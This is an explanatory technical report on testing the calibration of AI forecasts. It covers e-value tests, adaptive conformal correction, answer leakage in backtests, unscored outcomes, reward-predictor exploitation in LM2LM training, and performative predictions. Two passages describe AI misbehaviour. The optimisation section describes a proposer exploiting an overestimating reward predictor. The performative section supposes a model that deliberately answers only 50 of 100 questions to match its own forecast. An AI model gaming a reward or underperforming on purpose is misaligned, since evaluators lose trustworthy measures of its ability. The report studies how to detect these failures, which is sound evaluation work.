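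**Asking for the scores one at a time.** Economists have long split a joint forecast of several numbers into a chain of conditional forecasts, as Knüppel and colleagues describe, because an ideal forecaster's PIT values are then independent. With a language model, the evaluator can reveal each score before asking about the next. Suppose a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 9.5 points and a correlation of 0.71, and the first score is 10 points above its forecast. The forecaster should then raise its next forecast by 7.1 points and reduce that forecast's standard deviation to 6.7 points. This method yields 20 usable PIT values per system, but they test forecasts made with more information than a user would have about an untested system. The result can also depend on the order of the benchmarks.

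### Tests that stay valid after every look

Evaluators often check results as they come in. If they run an ordinary 5% test after each new outcome and stop at the first rejection, they will reject a perfect forecaster far more often than 5% of the time. Testing only at the end can miss biases that cancel out over the full period. Arnold and colleagues describe a weather forecaster whose bias changes direction halfway through the year, so the PIT histogram for the whole year looks almost flat.

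Their solution uses e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated, like the payoff of a fair $1 bet against the forecaster. The evaluator starts with $1 and, before each outcome, chooses a payoff for every possible PIT value. The payoffs must average 1 over the range from 0 to 1, so the evaluator cannot expect to profit if the PIT is uniform. The evaluator reinvests everything, so the capital is the product of all the payoffs so far. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches $20 is at most 1/20 if the forecasts are calibrated. The evaluator can therefore check the capital after every outcome and reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as it reaches $20.

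Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model's forecasts are too high and chooses a payoff of 1.4 for PIT values up to 0.5 and 0.6 for the rest. In the earlier example, 65 of 100 scores were at or below their stated medians. If the outcomes arrived one at a time, the capital at the end would be

1.4⁶⁵ × 0.6³⁵ = $54,

which is enough to reject. If only 50 scores had fallen below their medians, the evaluator would have lost nearly everything.

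An evaluator who doesn't know what fault to expect can learn it from the data as they arrive. Arnold and colleagues fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, to the PIT values seen so far and use its density as the payoff for the next one. The beta distribution can capture slopes, humps and U shapes. In their simulations, the method's power was competitive with that of tests that fix the sample size in advance.

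Payoffs can be multiplied only if each bet is fair given the results of the earlier ones, and bets on overlapping forecasts may not be. For forecasts made four weeks ahead, Arnold and colleagues split the weeks into four interleaved series (weeks 1, 5, 9 and so on, then weeks 2, 6, 10 and so on), multiply the payoffs within each series and average the four results. This gives a valid e-value at a date fixed beforehand. But an evaluator who may stop at any time could use hints about pending outcomes to decide when to stop. To allow for this, Arnold and colleagues average the highest capital each series has reached and raise the threshold for that average, here from $20 to about $75.

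An average of e-values is always an e-value, even when they depend on one another, so the evaluator can test the ten AI systems by averaging the 20 payoffs for each system and multiplying the ten averages. If 13 of each system's 20 scores fall below their medians, each average is 0.65 × 1.4 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 1.12, and the capital after ten systems is only $3.11. Multiplying all 200 payoffs as if the scores were independent would have produced almost $3,000 from the same data.

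### Correcting forecasts without assuming independence

Split conformal prediction, which widens intervals by an amount based on past misses, needs old and new cases to be exchangeable. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop this assumption by adjusting the correction after every outcome. Their method keeps a working miss rate, a, and builds each interval as if a were the target. With a true target of δ,

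new a = old a + γ(δ − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers a by 0.0045, which makes the next interval wider, and a hit raises it by 0.0005.

The long-run guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. If a falls below 0, the method gives an infinite interval, which cannot miss, so a rises again. If a exceeds 1, it gives an empty interval, which always misses. So a can never leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ. The total change in a after T outcomes is γ times (Tδ − number of misses), and because that total is bounded, the share of misses must approach δ. Starting from a = δ = 0.1, the difference is at most

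(0.9 + γ)/(γT).

This bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, however dependent. With a step size of γ = 0.005, it is 18 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 1.8 after 10,000. A step size of 0.05 reduces it to 1.9 points after 1,000 outcomes, but three misses in a row are then enough to make the interval infinite.

Gibbs and Candès used the smaller step size to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks. A fixed correction clearly failed at times for four of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals kept coverage close to 90% over two-year windows for all 12.

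MultiQT, the method that Ding and colleagues published in December 2025, corrects a whole list of quantiles. It keeps an offset for each level and repeats three steps:

1. Add the offsets to the model's quantiles.
2. If any of the results cross, replace them with the closest list that never decreases, and state that list.
3. Once the outcome is known, move each offset as the quantile tracker does, up by ηα after an outcome above the stated quantile and down by η(1 − α) otherwise, where η is the step size.

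The update in step 3 uses the hits and misses of the stated quantiles but applies them to the offsets from before the repair. Suppose those offsets put the median at 66 and the 0.75-quantile at 64, so MultiQT states 65 for both. With η = 4, an outcome of 70 raises the unrepaired values to 68 and 67, and an outcome of 60 lowers them to 64 and 63. In both cases the crossing shrinks from 2 points to 1, if the model's own quantiles stay the same. Running a separate tracker for each level lacks this correction, and on forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths it produced crossed quantiles 87% of the time.

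With MultiQT, the share of outcomes at or below each stated quantile approaches that quantile's level for any sequence of outcomes, as long as the model's errors are bounded. The proven bound on the remaining gap is loose. With five levels from 0.05 to 0.95, errors of up to 50 points and a step size of 5, it falls to 10 percentage points only after a million forecasts. MultiQT did far better than this when Ding and colleagues applied it to COVID-19 forecasts from 15 teams for 50 US states, in series of 68 to 152 weeks. It brought most teams' average calibration error close to zero, and the pinball loss stayed about the same or improved slightly. The method also works when outcomes arrive late, though the bound gets looser as the delay grows.

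Both guarantees hold on average over time, not for each case. Ding and colleagues describe their guarantee as a version of PIT calibration at a finite number of levels, and leave conditional quantile calibration to future work. In the earlier example, a model stated the same uncertainty for easy and hard questions, and conformal prediction gave 100% coverage on the easy ones and 80% on the hard ones. If the two kinds arrive in random order, adaptive conformal inference ends up with roughly the same coverage on each, because it uses a single working miss rate for both.

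Neither method can correct forecasts that a model has already issued. If the model states 20 score distributions for a new AI system and misjudges that system's ability, it has made all 20 errors before the first score arrives. The correction then applies only to forecasts for the next system, whose ability the model may misjudge in the other direction.

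## When the test cases do not represent deployment

Every test so far assumes that the scored cases resemble the cases people will use the forecasts for. If they don't, a larger test set gives a more precise estimate of calibration on the scored cases, but that estimate may still be wrong for deployment.

An auto-calibrated forecaster can stay calibrated when deployment differs from the test cases in some ways. The two-type model had a flat PIT histogram on equal numbers of type A tasks (scores from 20 to 40) and type B tasks (60 to 80). If 80% of the tasks in deployment are type A, 80% of scores fall below the model's stated median, because the scores below it are exactly the type A scores. A forecaster who states the right distribution for each type stays calibrated under any mix of the two.

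A forecaster that always states the overall distribution of the test scores is auto-calibrated on the test too. In deployment it still gives a 50% chance to scores of at most 40, but 80% of scores are that low. Auto-calibration carries over to deployment only if, for each stated distribution, the outcomes are distributed as they were in the test. Checking the two task types separately during the test would have exposed the risk.

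### Leaked answers

Outcomes can take months or years to arrive, so researchers often backtest. They set a date in the past, ask the model about later events and score the answers immediately. Leakage occurs when the model has information from after the chosen date. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leakage through the model's weights from leakage through its inputs. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives an example of leakage through the weights. A model given a 2021 statement by the US central bank may draw on training data showing that inflation rose afterwards.

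Evaluators usually guard against this by asking only about outcomes after the month in which the developer says the model's training data end, as Qin and Andriushchenko did. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish these cut-off dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, and don't guarantee that the training data contain nothing later. The date may also cover only the first stage of training. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 answered that it had no information about any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When its instructions gave the cut-off as November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. This isn't conclusive evidence of later training data, since the press had discussed such a visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date as the limit, or adding a buffer of a few months to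 the stated cut-off.

Cut-offs do not stop a model from finding answers through search. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, researched about 390 resolved questions using the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some pages had old publication dates but newer text, and others had a sidebar of recent headlines or a wrong date. A page can also reveal an answer by omission, as when a timeline of conflicts up to 2025 mentions no war between two countries. On 93 questions with a revealing page, a model's Brier score was 0.24 with leak-free pages and 0.11 with pages that leaked strongly.

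The ranking of search results can reveal later events even when the pages themselves contain nothing new. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, probably because today's search engine ranked the results. Filtering by content helps, but in *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of 10,000 filtered search results still leaked. If leaks are independent, a model that reads 50 such results has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one leak.

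Leakage can hide overconfidence. Suppose a model's stated standard deviations are three quarters of the right size, so its 90% intervals cover 78% of outcomes. If leaked information moves each forecast halfway to the outcome, the errors halve and intervals of the same width cover 99%. If half of the test questions leak like this, overall coverage is 88%. The pooled PIT histogram also looks nearly flat, with 54% of values between 0.25 and 0.75, because the hump-shaped histogram of the leaked questions offsets the U-shaped histogram of the rest.

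Splitting the questions at the cut-off date would separate the two shapes. But Zhang and Stadie (2026) argue in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a difference between the two sides does not prove leakage. Training data is legitimately more informative about the period near a model's cut-off, so forecasts get worse as events move further past it. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cut-offs, and four still did better on the older questions, which is the pattern that auditors treat as a sign of leakage. They also prove that equal scores on both sides do not rule leakage out, so EvalCast's similar errors before and after the cut-off are only weak evidence against leakage.

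Their remedies need outside information:

- **A jump at the cut-off.** Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes stop at the cut-off. A sudden change in the score there suggests leakage. Zhang and Stadie found one for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cut-off, worth 0.078 on the Brier score.
- **A clean control.** This is a model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes but whose knowledge fades in the same way. If the tested model's Brier score worsens by 0.06 across the cut-off and the control's by 0.02, leakage accounts for 0.04.

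The surest remedy is to collect forecasts before the outcomes exist. To avoid waiting for new outcomes each time models are compared, Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, ran searches for 150 open questions on four search services every two days and saved the results. Models can later forecast from the saved results if they were released before the questions opened. When Tao and colleagues repeated the searches on 60 settled questions, date-filtered results nearly stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of them, depending on the service.

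### Outcomes that never get scored

Suppose a model forecasts how many days each of many projects will take, and correctly gives each a uniform distribution from 0 to 100 days. If an evaluator scores the finished projects after 40 days, every PIT value will be at or below 0.4. The forecasts will look far too high because the evaluation leaves out the slower projects, which are still running.

Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. It could only resolve to "no" before 2026, the year she would have turned 100. Questions that resolved early in this way make up at least 3.8% of a test set by Halawi and colleagues and at least 10% of another by Tao and colleagues (a different group from ForecastGym's).

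Paleka and colleagues propose using only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the scoring date. For the projects, that means waiting 100 days. An evaluator who can't wait can apply Wessel and Allen's two conditions for outcomes within a range. The first is that F(Y)/F(40) should be uniformly distributed among the finished projects. The second is that the share of projects that have finished should match the average F(40), here 40%.

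Other outcomes stay unknown because nobody produces or reports them. EvalCast contains only scores that appeared in papers, and a benchmark that proves too easy may never appear in one. Questions generated from news can miss failures. Journalists write less about a company after it closes, so a question generator is unlikely to produce a question about its revenue in the following quarter, which was zero. In a laboratory, researchers run the experiments they believe in. If they chose experiments by the forecast alone, an auto-calibrated forecaster would remain calibrated on the chosen experiments, but researchers also use hunches and pilot results. If they report only the changes that helped, and the model's median forecast was zero effect for every change, all the reported outcomes lie above the median.

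If some forecasts were never scored, the scored cases may not represent the rest, but this gap is visible only if someone logged every forecast. Suppose a model issued 200 intervals, 150 have outcomes, and 135 of those outcomes fall inside their intervals. Coverage among the scored cases is 90%, but coverage over all 200 could be anywhere from 67.5% to 92.5%, depending on the missing 50 outcomes. Comparing the stated medians of the scored and unscored cases can reveal some kinds of selection, but matching medians don't rule it out. To narrow the range, the laboratory has to run some of the experiments it skipped, chosen at random.

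### Optimising against the forecast

An unchanged forecaster can become less accurate when someone searches for cases that it rates highly. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an example of this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. Their method, LM2LM, used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach one language model to propose improvements to training recipes. The reward was mainly the gain predicted by a second model, GPT-6 Sol, because a real training run for every proposal would have been far too expensive. The predictor's weights never changed, and it read a list of real experiments and their results before each prediction.

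At several points in training, the researchers ran four proposals for each of 60 test situations and checked how often the predictor had ranked a pair correctly. With a fixed list of 100 experiments, accuracy fell from 0.72 at step 16 to 0.37 at step 128, which is worse than guessing. The predictor also overestimated rewards by a growing amount. Rewards were gains divided by a typical size for the task, and by step 96 the predicted rewards were about 2.0 too high on average.

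For example, one change to NanoChat, a family of small language models, altered the number of tokens the model processes before each weight update. None of the 100 experiments had tried this change. The predictor gave it a reward of 0.7 to 1.25, but the real reward was about −1.46. Because training reinforces whatever earns a high reward, the share of NanoChat proposals containing the change rose from about 30% to 79% by step 64.

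LM2LM counters this by pausing training, running the 31 to 38 proposals that the predictor rates highest, and adding the results to its list. After the first pause, the predicted reward for the NanoChat change fell to −1.66, and its share of proposals dropped to 8%. At step 128, ranking accuracy was 0.61 and the average overestimate was only 0.17. Without the new results, the predictor's ranking accuracy on the same proposals was 0.44, so the new results caused the improvement.

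Lin and colleagues also tried running randomly chosen proposals at each pause. They judged this variant by the real gains of its final proposals, not by ranking accuracy. Those gains averaged 0.011 bits per byte, against 0.017 when they ran the top-rated proposals. The first random batch contained no example of the harmful NanoChat change, so the predictor kept rewarding it until the second batch, after step 40. Even then the proposer took time to adjust, and the change's share of NanoChat proposals peaked at 80% at step 48. Running the top-rated proposals catches such errors early because training amplifies overestimates among them, whereas the proposer just makes underrated proposals less often.

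Bad luck probably contributed to the difference. The random batch included a change to another family of models that happened to help in its single run. The predictor then favoured that change, which made up 53% of the proposals in that family's test situations and did harm there on average. Adding 100 random records before training, instead of during it, gave an average gain of 0.015.

A laboratory can't estimate overall coverage from top-rated cases alone. Suppose it measures the top tenth of its proposals and finds that 60% of the results lie inside their 90% intervals. Overall coverage could then be anywhere from 6%, if all the other intervals would miss, to 96%, if none would. Overestimates also concentrate among the top-rated cases, so coverage there will often be worse than in the rest. LM2LM's predictor outputs only a median, so nobody could measure its interval coverage even on the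 proposals that Lin and colleagues ran.

### A new version, tool or group of users

A new model version may state a different distribution for the same question, so PIT values from the old version may not show how well the new one is calibrated. Results can also change when the model stays the same. In QuantSightBench, a different prompt moved coverage by about seven points. In ForecastGym, switching the search service changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four models differed by only 0.027 when they used the same service. Any correction fitted to the old set-up's misses may also be wrong for the new one.

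A new version's training data probably extend further than the old version's and may include the answers to the old test questions. Instead of reusing those questions, the evaluator can give both versions the same unresolved questions and compare their intervals without waiting for the outcomes. If the old version's 90% intervals had the right coverage and the new version's are 20% narrower, the new version is either more accurate or more overconfident. If its errors are no smaller, its intervals will cover about 81% of outcomes.

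A new group of users can change the mix of questions even when the forecaster stays the same. In the earlier example, the corrected intervals covered 100% of outcomes on easy questions and 80% on hard ones, or 90% on an even mix. If 80% of users' questions are hard, coverage falls to 84%. Public test sets can have very uneven mixes. More than half of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench concerned security and defence, according to a breakdown by the benchmark's developers that Paleka and colleagues reproduce.

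The evaluator can detect such a change before the outcomes are known, by checking for a shift in the topics of incoming questions or in the medians and interval widths the model states for them. The evaluator can then reweight the old results by each group's new share of questions, as in the calculation of 84%. This works only if the test had enough cases in each group and questions within a group are as difficult as before.

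### Forecasts that change their outcomes

A forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers onto other roads. Researchers call such forecasts performative predictions, a term that *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces to Perdomo and colleagues in 2020.

Suppose a government will release silver from a stockpile if the published median for the deficit is above 30 million ounces. The deficit will be about 55 million ounces without a release and 5 million with one. A median above 30 million therefore leads to a deficit of about 5 million, and any other median leads to one of about 55 million, so no published distribution can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a correct forecast as a fixed point, a distribution that the outcome still follows after publication, and shows that one does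 not always exist.

Their remedy is to forecast the outcome separately for each action, giving 55 million without a release and 5 million with one. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome.

Scoring such forecasts is harder because only the chosen action produces an outcome. A forecaster who is much surer about the deficit without a release could falsely predict that releasing silver would lead to disaster. The government would then hold back, and nobody could score that prediction. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail here. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasts that are not split by action. For yes-or-no events that the forecast influences only to a limited degree,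 they find scoring rules under which the report with the best expected score is as close as desired to a fixed point. They also prove that this is impossible when there are more than two possible outcomes, as in most numeric forecasts.

A model that predicts its own benchmark score can influence the outcome. Suppose it could answer 80 of 100 questions correctly but predicts a score of 50, then gives exactly 50 right answers. Its forecast is perfectly sharp and has a CRPS of zero, yet greatly understates the model's ability. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows, in a model of yes-or-no forecasts, that strictly proper scoring rules do not deter this kind of manipulation.

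An experiment can detect the problem, which calibration tests miss because the forecasts match the outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention tests for cases in which the prediction affects the outcome, such as when a loan keeps a business running. For benchmark scores, the evaluator could show the model its own forecast before a random half of the tests and a different number before the rest. If the model's scores move towards the number shown, the forecast is affecting the outcome. In normal use, the model should make the forecast in one session and take the test in another, where it can't see the forecast. This prevents the forecast from directly affecting the score, although the model might still reason its way to the same target in both sessions.

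### What a past test can cover

Suppose a model passed a perfect test of auto-calibration on old data. Whether the result still holds depends on what has changed:

| Problem | Does auto-calibration on the old data carry over? |
|---|---|
| Leaked answers | No, because the model will lack that information in use |
| Missing outcomes | Only if the forecast alone determined which cases got scored |
| Optimisation against the forecast | Only if it changes how often each forecast occurs, and not what follows it |
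| New mix of questions | On the same condition |
| New version, prompt or tool | No, because the forecasts come from a different system |
| Forecasts that affect outcomes | Only if people saw the old forecasts and reacted as they will in future |

Calibration tests on past data cannot cover a model version that has made no forecasts, a kind of proposal nobody has tried, or the public's reaction to forecasts that were previously secret. The outcomes needed to test these cases don't exist yet, so the evaluator has to keep collecting outcomes as they occur.

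### A monitoring routine

1. **Date and store every forecast.** The record should include the question, the full list of quantiles, the model version, the prompt and any search results the model read. It should also include forecasts whose outcomes may never arrive, so that the missing share stays visible.

2. **Audit at random.** Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 proposed changes a month and runs the 100 with the highest predicted gains. It should also run, say, 50 of the other 900, drawn at random. If the 90% intervals contain 60 of the first 100 results and 46 of the 50, estimated coverage over all the proposals is

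   0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 92% = 88.8%,

   with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Simply pooling the 150 results would give 71%, because the top-rated proposals would count for too much.

3. **Compare the audit with current use.** Each month, the evaluator compares the mix of topics, stated medians and interval widths with those in the last full check, and reweights or repeats the check if they have moved. Tests on the accumulating outcomes should allow for repeated looks, for instance by using e-values.

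4. **Track the effect of publication.** Where people may act on the forecasts, the evaluator can withhold a random share of them and compare the outcomes. For a single national figure such as the silver deficit this is impossible, and forecasts for each possible action are the better choice.

5. **Start a fresh check at each change of version, prompt or tool.** The new system gets new questions, and its count of misses starts from zero. After 20 independent outcomes, six misses are enough to reject its 90% intervals at the 5% level. But a system with a true coverage of 80% will miss that often only about one time in five, so passing this early check means little. Detecting such a shortfall reliably takes about 86 outcomes, and the laboratory should keep the old version available until they have arrived.
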